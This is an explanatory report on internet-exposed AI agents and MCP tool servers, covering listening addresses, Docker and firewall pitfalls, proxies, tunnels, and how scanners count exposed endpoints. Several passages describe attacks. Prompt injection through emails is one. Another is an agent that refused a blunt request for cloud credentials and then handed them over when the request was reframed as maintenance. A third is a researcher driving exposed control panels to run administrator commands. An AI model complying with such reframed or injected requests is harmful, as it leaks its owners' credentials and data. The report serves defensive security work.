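# Securing AI agents exposed to the public internet

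## What an exposed agent endpoint is

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database client or a mailbox. An endpoint is a network address and port at which a program accepts requests. An endpoint is exposed if any address on the public internet can reach it, even if it requires a login. An agent usually has several endpoints belonging to different programs, and what a stranger can do depends a great deal on which one they reach.

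### What an agent adds to a web service

An ordinary web service performs a fixed set of operations. A shop's order-tracking page, for example, takes an order number, runs a query that a programmer wrote, and shows the result. To get anything else out of it, someone has to find a bug in the code. In an agent, a language model chooses the next action based on text, which can contain requests for nearly anything. The agent also stores credentials for other systems, because it has to log in to the database to look up a customer and to the mail provider to answer an email. Its tools use those credentials as soon as the model chooses an action, often without anyone reviewing it first.

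MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, singled out this combination in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that spread very quickly in January 2026. OpenClaw makes decisions and acts across its user's systems without continuous human oversight. According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the cyber agencies of the United States and four allies define agentic AI similarly in their joint guidance of May 2026.

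There is some experimental evidence that the software around the model matters as well as the model. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 attack tests on OpenClaw and five products derived from it, and found the complete agents considerably riskier than the models inside them. One of their comparisons holds the model fixed. With Kimi-K2.5 as the model, attempts to spread from one machine to others succeeded 8.33% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.67% of the time in a variant called KimiClaw. (Those percentages look like one and eight successes out of twelve, so the size of the gap is rough.)

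When the model is the only safeguard against a harmful request, the wording of the request can determine whether the agent carries it out. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes an agent that refused a blunt request for cloud credentials but handed them over when testers presented the same action as routine maintenance.

### The example agent

The parts are easier to follow in a single case. Consider an invented one: a small online shop runs a customer-support agent on one rented cloud server. The agent has read and write access to a database of 50,000 customer records and to the support mailbox that the staff share. Its parts and connections are these:

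- The control panel, on port 18789, is the web page where staff configure the agent and give it orders. It passes those orders to the agent program.
- The agent program sends text to the model server, receives the model's choice of action, and passes that choice to the tool server.
- The model server, on port 11434, runs the language model.
- The tool server, on port 8000, offers functions such as finding a customer, changing a record and sending an email. It stores the database password and the mailbox credentials.
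- The customer database accepts connections from the tool server.
- The support mailbox sits with an email provider and takes mail from anybody. The agent program reads it through the tool server.

Plenty of real agents use a model hosted by an AI company instead, in which case the owner has no model server to protect.

### Addresses, ports and logins

An address identifies a machine on a network, and a public address can receive traffic from the rest of the internet. A port is a number that identifies one program on that machine. A program that waits for requests on a port is listening on it. Most products come with a default port, and the defaults are widely known. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) built a honeypot, a decoy service that records what attackers do to it. It imitates popular AI software, and each imitation listens on the port where a scanner would expect it: 11434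 for the model server Ollama and 18789 for OpenClaw's control panel.

A program's settings also determine which of the machine's addresses it listens on. The loopback address, 127.0.0.1, accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. The setting 0.0.0.0 means all of the machine's addresses, including any public one. A firewall passes or drops traffic according to rules about where it comes from and which port it is for. A program listening on 0.0.0.0 is therefore unreachable from outside if a firewall drops all outside traffic to its port.

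Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines what an authenticated caller may do. A product can have authentication but very little authorization, as OpenClaw shows. According to its documentation page *Network exposure*, the control panel requires a login by default, normally a shared token. But anyone who presents that token over the web interface gets full operator rights, even if they ask for narrower ones. If the shop lent the token to a temporary worker who only needed to read conversations, the worker could also reconfigure the agent.

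### How an agent calls its tools

Most tool servers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the agent application, and it runs a separate client component to communicate with each tool server. A local server can run as a subprocess of the host and exchange messages with it directly, without opening a port. A remote server takes requests over HTTP, as a website does, so it listens on a port that outsiders may be able to reach. The shop's tool server uses HTTP, even though it runs on the same machine as the agent program.

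An exchange runs as follows.

1. In the handshake, client and server tell each other which protocol version and features they support. The version that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced on 28 July retired this step. Each request now carries that information itself, and a client that wants the server's details beforehand can send an optional discovery request.
2. The client asks for the list of tools. The server returns a name for each, a description in ordinary language, and a specification of the inputs.
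3. The client sends a tool call, consisting of a tool's name and the inputs. The server runs the function and returns the result.

The handshake still matters in practice, since Wiz found that nearly all the exposed servers it examined use the original 2024 version.

The model reaches the tool server only through the host. The host gathers the tool descriptions and makes them available to the model, according to the developer overview from Model Context Protocol (2026). When the model picks a tool, the host intercepts the choice, routes the call to the right server, and adds the result to the conversation. Suppose a customer emails the shop to say that a refund has not arrived. The model reads the email and picks the lookup function, with the customer's address as the input. The client sends the call to the tool server, which logs in to the database with its stored password, fetches the record,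 and returns it. The model then drafts an answer and picks the function that sends mail.

Steps 1 to 3 don't require the client to use a language model. Any program that can request the list will receive the name and input format of every tool the server offers, and can then call those tools. Because every server sends the list in the same form, one generic client works with any MCP server, whereas a company's custom interface normally has to be learned separately. This is a difference of degree, as Wiz concedes, because ordinary web interfaces can also publish a machine-readable catalogue, but MCP makes the catalogue part of the protocol. Removing the handshake has not made it harder for strangers to use a server, because a client can now send a tool call without any preliminary steps.

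### Four ways in

An intruder gains the most from the control panel, because it provides the same access the owner has. In a January 2026 case that MITRE investigated, a security researcher found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control panels. The researcher read credentials for connected applications from the configuration file, then used the chat window to get the agent to run commands with full administrator rights inside its container (the isolated environment where the software ran). Someone who reached the shop's panel could ask for a list of customers in plain English, without knowing anything about databases.

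The tool server lets a caller bypass the model, so any privacy instructions the shop has given the model have no effect. Wiz describes some of these servers as privileged proxies, which require no login from the caller but log in to the system behind them with a stored credential. The database treats a stranger's query as legitimate because it comes from the usual program with the correct password.

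The shop's model server gives no direct access to customer records, so exposing it matters less unless its software has a flaw. Ollama, a widely used model server, has no built-in login, and according to *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), its interface lets callers download, copy and delete models as well as run them. A stranger who reaches the shop's port 11434 gets free computing time and could delete the model the agent depends on. Hammouchi and Lenzini point to a flaw in Ollama, disclosed in 2024, that could give remote attackers full administrator rights where the server listened on all addresses. If the tool server runs on the same rented machine, those rights also give access to its stored passwords.

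An attacker can reach an agent through the messages it reads, even without an open port. Prompt injection is text written to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions and placed where the agent will read it. The OpenClaw documentation page *Prompt injection* warns that it works even if only the owner can message the agent, because emails, web pages and attachments can all carry instructions. The shop cannot block this with a firewall, because its support mailbox has to accept mail from strangers.

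The same page cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, in which success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro (newer models have since replaced both). Even at 0.5%, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have a 63% chance of at least one success if each were an independent attempt. That assumption is crude, since a model that resists a trick once will probably resist it again. But attackers who adapt do far better than the contest average, with published success rates above 80% against advanced defences.

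### Exposed, unauthenticated and exploitable

Published reports often blur the terms "exposed", "unauthenticated" and "exploitable", though the differences can greatly change what a finding means. An exposed endpoint is reachable from anywhere on the internet. An unauthenticated endpoint serves callers without establishing who they are. An exploitable endpoint lets an outsider read or do something the owner did not intend. An endpoint can have any of these properties without the others.

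| Setup | Exposed | Unauthenticated | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's tool server on a public address, no login | Yes | Yes | Yes: anyone can query the customer records |
| The shop's control panel on a public address, long random token, no known flaw | Yes | No | Not by any known route through the panel |
| The shop's tool server on the loopback address, no login | No | Yes | Not directly, though an intruder already on the machine could call it |
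| A control panel on the loopback address of its owner's laptop, token set, flawed version | No | No | Yes, if the owner follows a malicious link |

An agent on a laptop can be exposed even if it listens only on the loopback address. GitLab's advisory describes a flaw in OpenClaw that meant a malicious link could send the owner's token to an attacker, who could then take control of the agent. Listening only on loopback didn't prevent this because the owner's own browser made the outgoing connection.

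Exposed endpoints often still require a login. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 21,639 exposed control panels on 31 January 2026, most of which required a token. Censys identified the panels by their web page titles, which don't show what lies past the login. Xu and colleagues use "exposed" more narrowly, counting a public address only if it returns the expected Ollama reply. Ollama has no login of its own, so the servers they count are for practical purposes unauthenticated. The two studies' totals therefore measure different things.

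Open access does not always lead to harm. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 40.55% of 7,973 reachable tool servers offered their tools with no login. Most of a random sample of these were tests or demonstrations with no visible sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer system, from which anybody could have fetched more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. According to Wiz, about 70% of exposed servers list their tools to an anonymous caller, about 42% return real data when called, and about 10% have a sensitive system behind them. Some owners intend anonymous access, for instance to public information, in which case there is nothing to exploit.

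Requiring a login does not guarantee that a server is secure either. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that use OAuth, a standard for granting one program limited access to an account on another, and found at least one flaw in every server. They could test only these 119 out of 2,428, so the sample is not random, and a flaw in a login procedure is not always enough to allow a break-in.

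Confusing a lack of OAuth with a lack of any login can change a headline figure considerably. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of the 414 tool servers tested lack OAuth, and treats this as evidence that such servers fall short of a minimum security standard. But a server without OAuth may still require a password or key. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 69.55% of servers lack OAuth, while only 40.55% lack a login of any kind. The difference is 2,312 servers that require a fixed token or key from every caller.

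## How agents become reachable from the internet

People usually install agent software for use on one machine and open it to the internet later so they can reach it from elsewhere. The shop's owner, for example, might want to check the control panel from a phone. Chat services are another common reason. According to Kunpeng, Huawei's server-processor business, platforms such as WeChat and WhatsApp typically push messages to the agent's server, so OpenClaw's features for them stop working if the owner cuts off public access.

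### The listening address

The simplest route is a change to one setting. An operator installs a program that listens on 127.0.0.1, finds that a laptop elsewhere can't connect, and changes the address to 0.0.0.0, which makes the program listen on all of the machine's addresses. OpenClaw calls these two settings `loopback` and `lan`. The name `lan`, short for local area network, is misleading on a rented server, where those addresses normally include a public one. Some programs listen on all addresses by default. For example, a gateway in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code listens on 0.0.0.0, port 8080, unless the operator picks another address.

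Suppose the shop's tool server, which has no login, listens on 0.0.0.0. The shop's machine has the public address 203.0.113.10, and a stranger at 198.51.100.7 asks to open a connection to port 8000. (Both addresses come from ranges reserved for examples.)

1. Routers carry the packet to the cloud provider, whose firewall has a rule allowing port 8000 and passes the packet on.
2. The server's own firewall has no rule against it.
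3. The operating system looks for a program listening on port 8000 at 203.0.113.10. The tool server's 0.0.0.0 matches every address of the machine, so the connection opens.
4. The stranger sends a tool call, and the tool server fetches a customer record and returns it.

The owner then changes one line of the tool server's configuration and restarts it:

```
host = "0.0.0.0"      # before
host = "127.0.0.1"    # after
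```

The stranger's next packet passes through steps 1 and 2 as before. At step 3 the operating system finds that the tool server on port 8000 is listening only on 127.0.0.1, so it refuses the connection and the tool server receives nothing. Sending packets to 127.0.0.1 instead won't help the stranger, because that address always means the sender's own machine. The agent program runs on the same server and calls the tool server at 127.0.0.1, so customers notice no difference.

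The server's list of listening programs reveals the mistake by showing 0.0.0.0:8000 instead of 127.0.0.1:8000. From outside, an immediate refusal usually means that the packet reached the machine but no program was listening, while a timeout usually means that a firewall dropped the packet. The stranger in the example now gets a refusal, so both firewalls are still open and only one line of configuration protects the shop.

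Bugs can have the same effect as a wrong setting. GitLab's *GHSA-qw99-grcx-4pvm* (2026) describes a relay for OpenClaw's Chrome extension that treated 0.0.0.0 as a loopback address and so could listen on every interface.

### Containers and the host firewall

A container has its own loopback address, 127.0.0.1. If OpenClaw listens on that address inside a container, only programs in that container can reach it. Traffic from the host machine arrives on the container's virtual network card, so even the owner's browser on the same computer can't connect.

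To make a program reachable from outside its container in Docker, the most widely used container software, the owner has to set the program to listen on 0.0.0.0 inside the container and publish a port. Publishing a port makes Docker pass traffic from a port on the host to the container. Docker publishes the port on all of the host's addresses, including any public one, unless the owner specifies an address.

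An owner might then block port 18789 with ufw, a common firewall tool on Ubuntu Linux, and still be exposed, even though ufw lists the port as blocked. An ordinary ufw rule covers traffic addressed to the host itself. But when a packet arrives for a published port, Docker changes its destination to the container's private address, so Linux treats it as traffic to be forwarded and applies a different set of rules.

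OpenClaw recommends putting the blocking rules in a chain called DOCKER-USER, which Linux checks before Docker's own rules for accepting traffic. It warns that IPv6 needs matching rules because it uses separate tables, and that a rule naming a particular network card can silently do nothing on a server where the card has another name. Its instructions end with a port scan of the server's public address, a sensible check because the firewall's own listing can't show whether ports are still exposed.

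Publishing the port only on the host's loopback address is simpler. *OpenClaw Deploy*, ops-library's guide to automated installation, does this by default. The program can still listen on 0.0.0.0 inside the container, but only programs on the host can reach the published port.

### OpenClaw's disputed default

Docker also explains most of a public disagreement about OpenClaw's default listening address. Censys reported that the program listens locally by default. According to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organizations' security, reported that it listens on 0.0.0.0 and argued that the default should be 127.0.0.1. The actual default depends on the installation method and, for containers, on the version.

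| How the owner runs OpenClaw | Default listening address |
|---|---|
| Directly on a machine, version 2026.2.6-3 | 127.0.0.1 |
| With the Docker setup script | 0.0.0.0, inside the container |
| From the container image alone, version 2026.3.1 | 127.0.0.1, inside the container |
| In any container that OpenClaw detects, current documentation | 0.0.0.0, inside the container |

*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* quotes the line of source code in version 2026.2.6-3 that determines which address a directly installed OpenClaw listens on. The program uses the address given on the command line, or the one in the configuration file if none is given, or loopback if neither is set. This is the best evidence for direct installation. The analysis is mostly favorable to OpenClaw, but the quotation is specific and matches the current documentation.

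The Docker setup script, by contrast, defaults to `lan` so that a browser on the host can reach the control panel, according to OpenClaw's *Networking and storage*. OpenClaw's manual Docker instructions set the same value. An earlier version of the script told users to choose `lan` when prompted. Koc's change to OpenClaw's code, *fix: allow docker cli container to connect to gateway*, made the script write the setting itself.

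OpenClaw's container image originally had a stricter default address. In version 2026.3.1, the build file starts the program on loopback, with a comment explaining that the owner must change this to reach it through a published port. OpenClaw now defaults to 0.0.0.0 if it detects a container and the owner has set no address. A test release in May 2026 extended the detection to Fly Machines, which customers rent from the hosting company Fly.io. OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* still gives loopback as the default inside a container, while *Network exposure* gives 0.0.0.0, which the release note supports.

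Censys was therefore right about direct installation, while SecurityScorecard was right about the Docker setup script but wrong to generalize from it. This is less certain for older versions, which may have been more permissive even according to the analysis that disputes SecurityScorecard's claim. In SecurityScorecard's scan, 39.5% of the panels still carried the product's first name, Clawdbot. It is also unclear how many of the exposed panels ran in Docker.

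Setting OpenClaw to listen on 0.0.0.0 doesn't remove its login. The program won't start on a non-loopback address unless it has a login method, and its developers tightened that check on 26 January 2026. This fits Censys's finding that most exposed panels required a token.

### Ollama's local default

Ollama also listens only on 127.0.0.1 by default, but it has no login, so it can't require one before accepting connections from other machines. The owner can change the address with the `OLLAMA_HOST` setting, and Ollama's instructions for sharing a model with other machines set it to 0.0.0.0.

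An owner can expose a program to the internet without meaning to. Suppose the shop moved its agent program into a container and left Ollama running directly on the host. The agent could no longer reach Ollama at 127.0.0.1, because inside the container that address refers to the container itself. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the host program must then listen on an address Docker can reach. The obvious choice is 0.0.0.0, but that also opens port 11434 on the host's public address. Using the host's address on Docker's private network would connect the two programs without opening the port to the internet.

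### Cloud firewall rules

Home computers usually sit behind a router that drops incoming connections unless the owner sets up forwarding. A rented server often has its own public address, and the provider's firewall may be the only thing blocking unwanted connections. SecurityScorecard found more than two thirds of exposed OpenClaw instances on two cloud providers, Alibaba Cloud (45%) and DigitalOcean (24.5%). Censys put Alibaba's share at 30% or more but cautioned that its view of the internet may inflate the figure.

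Operators often expose an agent by mistake while troubleshooting. An operator who can't connect to port 18789 suspects the firewall and adds a rule that allows traffic to that port from 0.0.0.0/0. In a firewall rule, 0.0.0.0/0 means any sender on the internet, which differs from its meaning as a listening address. The connection then works, and the operator leaves the rule in place. An empty rule list blocks all incoming traffic at some providers, but at others a new server is open until the customer attaches a firewall.

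The error is easy to find in the provider's console, where the rule pairs the agent's port with a source of 0.0.0.0/0 (or ::/0, the IPv6 equivalent). If the owner must open the port, OpenClaw recommends allowing only a short list of source addresses. A closed cloud firewall also protects against the Docker problem, because it drops packets before they reach the server and Docker's rules.

### Hosting platforms and public hostnames

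On a hosting platform, the operator uploads a program and the platform runs it, often at a public HTTPS address. The platform's proxy receives requests for that address and passes them to the program, which usually has to listen on 0.0.0.0 to receive them. The agent can therefore become public without the operator changing a firewall rule. If the address opens in a browser that has never logged in, the agent may be open to anyone. The browser's padlock shows only that the connection is encrypted, not that access is restricted.

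An obscure hostname offers little protection. Web certificates go into public logs, and SecurityScorecard searched such logs to find OpenClaw installations.

Some platforms leave the login to the customer. E2B rents out isolated machines for agents, and the sample code in its guide *OpenClaw gateway* starts OpenClaw in `lan` mode with a token. If the customer hasn't supplied a token, the code uses a placeholder printed in the guide. The code also turns off OpenClaw's check on which devices may connect, although OpenClaw has since made that setting ineffective.

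Other platforms put a login in front of everything they host. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) examined how much a server's login requirement depends on its platform. The sample contained all 29 remote tool servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial platform that lists and hosts them. The Smithery servers were the 50 most used, 50 from the middle of the ranking and 50 from much further down. Of the 179 servers, 76 accepted a connection within five seconds. Sohail requested the list of tools from each of these without logging in, and called none of the tools.

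| Result | Hosted by Smithery | Hosted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Required a login | 53 | 10 |
| Listed tools to anybody | 0 | 7 |
| Connection failed at a later step | 3 | 3 |
| Total reachable | 56 | 20 |

All 56 Smithery servers sat behind the platform's gateway, which requires an OAuth login before forwarding a request, so developers there get a login without configuring one. Elsewhere, 35% of the reachable servers listed their tools to anyone, close to the 40.55% that Zhou and colleagues found without a login in their much larger sample.

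A platform that requires a login by default removes one chance for a developer to forget it, and the shop could check for this before choosing where to host its tool server. But the measurements are not enough to conclude that platforms matter more than developers. The 53 Smithery results reflect one company's policy, so they are weak evidence about platforms in general. Sohail points out that careful developers may prefer Smithery in the first place, and an outside probe can't tell a platform's login from one that a developer set up. The group hosted elsewhere is small, and the measurements date from June 2025.

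### Tunnels

A tunnel can make a machine reachable from the internet even if it has no public address and no open firewall port. The owner runs a program on the machine that opens an outgoing connection to a tunnel provider. The provider assigns a hostname, accepts requests for it, and forwards them to the machine over that connection. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop this, because the machine opened the connection.

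Cloudflare Tunnel and ngrok work this way, as does Funnel, a feature of the private-network service Tailscale. Censys notes reports that many OpenClaw owners use Cloudflare Tunnel to avoid exposing the agent directly, though there are no reliable figures. The tunnel keeps port 18789 off the public address, but anyone with the hostname can still reach the control panel's login page unless the owner adds an access check at the provider. The SSH tunnel that OpenClaw recommends for remote use admits only people who can already log in to the server.

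With Tailscale, one word in OpenClaw's configuration determines who can reach the control panel. `serve` makes it available to devices on the owner's private network, and `funnel` makes it available to the whole internet. OpenClaw requires a login for Funnel. When OpenClaw stops, it removes any route it created. If the owner set up a Funnel separately, OpenClaw leaves it in place and only prints a warning.

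In each of these cases, the signs of exposure are a running tunnel program, a long-lived outgoing connection, or a hostname in the tunnel provider's account. A port scan of the machine does not detect the exposure.

### Reverse proxies and local connections

A reverse proxy receives outside requests and passes them to a program behind it. Owners often install one on the agent's own machine to get an encrypted web address. This setup creates a serious security flaw if the agent treats every connection from 127.0.0.1 as coming from its owner, because outside requests passed on by the proxy can also arrive from that address.

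Suppose the shop's control panel listens on loopback and skips the login for local connections. The owner installs nginx, a proxy, on port 443. When a stranger at 198.51.100.7 sends a request, nginx opens a second connection, from 127.0.0.1 to the panel on port 18789, and copies the request into it. The panel checks the sender's address on this second connection, finds 127.0.0.1, and lets the stranger in. A startup check that requires a login only when the panel listens on other addresses doesn't prevent this, because the panel still listens on loopback. One clue is that the panel's log lists internet visitors as 127.0.0.1.

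OpenClaw had this fault in its handler for BlueBubbles, a program that relays iMessages. BlueBubbles delivers each message to a web address on the agent, along with a password. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), OpenClaw accepted any request from a loopback address without checking the password, so a stranger who could reach the proxy could send forged messages. An agent that takes orders by message could well act on them. GitLab rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and lists nginx, ngrok, Cloudflare Tunnel and Tailscale among the affected setups.

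The flaw affected only some installations. BlueBubbles is an optional plugin, and the default iMessage connection was safe, according to *CVE-2026-26316 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for a nearly identical flaw. GitLab lists 2026.2.12 as the first repaired version and NVD lists 2026.2.13, so 2026.2.13 is the safer minimum.

Proxies can pass on the original sender's address in a header, usually `X-Forwarded-For`, but a stranger can send the same header with a false address such as 127.0.0.1. OpenClaw therefore has owners list the proxies they trust and set each one to overwrite the header instead of adding to what the visitor sent. If proxy headers arrive from an unlisted address, OpenClaw doesn't treat the connection as local, and rejects it if login is off. If a token or password is set, OpenClaw rejects connections from an unlisted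 proxy on the same machine, except those to plugin addresses that do their own checks.

These checks depend on the headers, which a forwarder that copies raw traffic does not add. Its connections would presumably still look local, so the token or password would have to keep strangers out.

### Accounts the security team does not know about

An agent can also be missing from all of the organization's inventories. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* points to employees who experiment, developers who run tests, and suppliers who adopt tools without formal review. Jeremy Turner, who leads the company's threat research, compares installing such an agent to hiring somebody and giving them access to whatever data is on the machine. SecurityScorecard, which sells security monitoring, gives no figure for how many exposed agents started this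 way.

A developer at the shop might open a personal cloud account to try a new version of the agent, copy the database password and mailbox credentials into it, and allow connections to port 18789 from anywhere in order to work from home. The shop's own server and firewall rules would not change, and a scan of its known addresses would not find the new agent. The first sign would likely be a database login from an unfamiliar address, a new device in the mailbox's sign-in history, or a cloud bill on an expense claim.

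## How many agents are exposed and how they are counted

There is no register of exposed agents, so researchers count them by scanning the internet. Published totals for OpenClaw alone ranged from about 21,000 to more than 220,000 between 31 January and 16 February 2026. Some of the difference was real growth, but much of it came from scanners using different methods and counting different things.

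### How a scan identifies an agent

If the shop left its control panel (port 18789) and tool server (port 8000) open to the internet, a scanner would usually find them in three stages.

1. It sends a connection request to a chosen port on every address. IPv4, the older address system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and Padilla cites a 2013 tool, ZMap, that can try them all in under an hour. An answer from port 18789 shows that some program is listening there, which need not be OpenClaw.
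2. It requests a page and compares the response with a fingerprint, meaning a set of features that identify the product. These can include the page title, the response headers, and the small icon that a browser displays on the tab. Scanners compare icons by their hash, a short code that is the same for identical files.
3. If the program uses a known protocol, the scanner starts a conversation in it. For the shop's tool server it would send the MCP handshake and check that the reply has the required form. An ordinary website that merely mentions MCP fails this test.

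Counts of OpenClaw control panels mostly stop at the second stage. The product has had three names, each with its own title and icon, so a fingerprint that covers only some of them misses panels under the others. According to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, SecurityScorecard used three icon hashes and 284 patterns of names in web certificates.

The handshake is a better test, but it will become less reliable because the July 2026 version of MCP dropped it. To find servers that support only the new version, a scanner will have to send the optional discovery request or request the tool list directly.

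Scanning by address also misses programs that respond only to requests for their hostname. Several websites can share one address, with a proxy that routes each request by hostname. If the shop put its tool server behind such a proxy, a probe of the bare address would get the proxy's default page. In Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a census from April 2026, 38.5% of the tool servers needed a hostname. Scanners collect hostnames from certificate logs, software directories and similar sources, but these collections are incomplete.

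### Counting tool servers

The final stage can change a total enormously. Zhou and colleagues searched two commercial scan databases, FOFA and Shodan, for traces of MCP such as characteristic headers and hostnames. After removing entries with the same address and port, they had 28,715 candidates. They sent each one a handshake and kept those that returned a valid reply, which left 7,973, or 28%. Stopping at the fingerprint would have given a total 3.6 times as large. (Some of the rejected candidates may have been real servers that had gone offline or that turned strangers away.)

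Two of the researchers then reviewed a random sample of 100 confirmed servers and found one that was not a real MCP server. That suggests about 80 errors in the full set, though with a sample this small the true error rate could be around 5%, or 400 servers. Even that would hardly affect the conclusions. The review did not cover rejected candidates, so it gives no estimate of how many real servers the handshake missed.

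Of these 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no login. These totals count endpoints, and one deployment can have several. When Zhou and colleagues examined 1,118 of the servers that use OAuth, they set aside 387 as redundant, for example because a domain and an address led to the same deployment. Another 32 turned out to need no login. If duplicates are equally common among the rest, the 7,973 endpoints belong to a little over 5,000 deployments.

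Censys found more servers with its own scanner. By 28 April 2026 it had found 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 addresses, and by 6 May it had found over 21,000 services. Most of the additional services were probably already online on 28 April, since Censys had started scanning only on 24 April.

The two totals also cover different groups. All of Censys's servers completed a handshake with an anonymous caller, and 11,379 of them listed at least one tool. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is therefore the 3,233 servers without a login. Censys counts each service separately, even when a proxy serves many of them, up to 177, from one address. That explains some of the gap, but 8,758 addresses is still well above 3,233. Zhou and colleagues counted only servers that two databases had already indexed, so their total is better read as a minimum.

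Censys also found that 89.4% of the services reported the March 2025 version of MCP, while Wiz found that nearly all reported the original 2024 version. Each result may mainly reflect the version the scanner requested, because a server that supports the requested version repeats it in the handshake. Both versions use the handshake, so the disagreement does not affect the counts.

### Database and email tools

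Censys sorted the services by matching the names of their tools against lists of patterns. The groups most relevant to an agent like the shop's are these:

| What the tools appear to do | Services |
|---|---|
| Query a database directly | 1,056 |
| Control the host system, including running commands | 687 |
| Send, receive or manage email, text messages and push notifications | 145 |
| Manage customer contacts and sales records | 43 |

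A service can fall into more than one group. The shop's tool server finds customers, changes records and sends email, so it might count towards three groups. It could also fall into none if its functions had unusual names, since Censys left services that fitted no category unclassified.

About 8% of the services advertised database access and about 1% advertised email. Many of the database tools accept any query in SQL, the standard language for reading and changing databases. But Censys never called a tool, and it points out that a tool may do nothing or may require a separate token when called. The 1,056 services are therefore an estimate of how many claim to offer database access. The number that would let a stranger read real records must be lower, as Wiz's tests of live servers also indicate.

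### Missing OAuth and missing logins

Padilla's 91.8% (380 of 414 servers) is the share of servers without OAuth, though Padilla at one point calls it the rate of unauthenticated servers. Padilla also directly counted, in the same study, the servers that let callers use their tools without a credential. In the scan of 21 July 2026, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) did so.

Padilla's selection of servers also raises the 91.8% figure. The scanner confirmed only servers that completed an anonymous handshake and set aside those that returned an authentication error. Padilla confirmed 640 servers over four scans, then left 226 out of the tests because they rejected every probe, had gone offline or sent malformed replies.

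The resulting bias can be bounded within the 640 servers, although Padilla writes that it cannot. If all 226 omitted servers had used OAuth, the share without it would be 380 of 640, or 59%. The bias cannot be bounded in this way for the servers that the handshake test had already excluded. Padilla also says the tests covered only servers that did not require authentication, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 23% and would make a lack of OAuth almost inevitable.

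Padilla's count of tool instances that can run shell commands also needs checking. The study reports 687 across 640 servers, but Censys had already published the same number for system-control services, in a census about twenty times larger. The match may be a coincidence, but the two figures are supposed to measure different things.

The best available estimate of the share of tool servers with no login is 40.55%, from Zhou and colleagues. Their sample is much larger and includes servers that require a token or OAuth.

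### Honeypots, demonstrations and short-lived servers

Some exposed servers are honeypots, decoys set up to be found. A scan that relies on fingerprints could easily count one like Hammouchi and Lenzini's as genuine. A handshake doesn't help if the decoy answers correctly. The sample review by Zhou and colleagues would not necessarily catch one either, because a good decoy offers a valid list of tools.

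Censys found a server named "prod-corp-mcp-server" that advertised the configuration of a production database and what looked like numerous API keys across 18 hosts. None of the data appeared legitimate, and Censys concluded that the server was probably a honeypot or an invented test deployment.

Demonstration servers are probably a larger part of the totals. They made up most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled. In the Censys data, 69 services are named "weather", like the server that beginners build in MCP's own tutorial. Nearly 43% of the services have the same set of tools as at least one other. In one group of 319, apparently related to local government, the services differ only in the area named in their titles. A shared toolset doesn't make a server harmless, though, because many companies could install the same database connector.

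Servers also come and go quickly. Padilla scanned four times in July 2026:

| Date | Candidates | Confirmed servers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as previews on hosting platforms, automated test runs, and developers' laptops going on and off the network.

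The scanner probably caused some of the turnover. Between 18 and 21 July, the number of confirmed servers more than tripled, while candidates rose by only 13%. Real servers are unlikely to have multiplied that fast, so the scanner probably became better at confirming them, or the earlier scan missed many. A scanner that inconsistent could also miss servers that were still running. Probing the missing servers several more times over the following days would have distinguished temporary failures from real disappearances.

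Padilla rated 41 of the 464 servers critical. Only nine of those (22%) were gone by 24 July, compared with 43% of the others. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the dangerous servers are not mainly the short-lived ones. Because servers come and go, a single scan also understates how many are exposed over a longer period. Padilla's largest scan confirmed 464 servers, but the four scans together found 640 within nine days.

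### AI software as a whole

Censys found 164,088 addresses running AI software in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, an increase of 63%, according to Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). The count covers 44 products, including model servers and databases, so it is much broader than a count of agents.

The product with the most exposed hosts is n8n, with 113,926. It is a workflow automation platform that predates its current use with AI, and some installations may have no language model connected. Their exposure still matters because n8n stores credentials for the services it connects.

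Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, counts 76,991 exposed n8n servers on a release with at least one critical vulnerability. That is three in four of the servers whose version Censys could read (89% of the total), or 68% of all exposed n8n servers. Censys inferred the vulnerabilities from version numbers, and Hinton notes that some can be exploited only under particular settings.

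OpenClaw comes second, with more than 54,000 exposed control panels, according to *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026). Its first release with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026, so it contributed nothing to the October 2025 total. If each panel has its own address, with none of the other products running there, OpenClaw accounts for about half of the increase, and the remaining products grew by about 30%. A single popular program can therefore greatly affect the headline growth rate.

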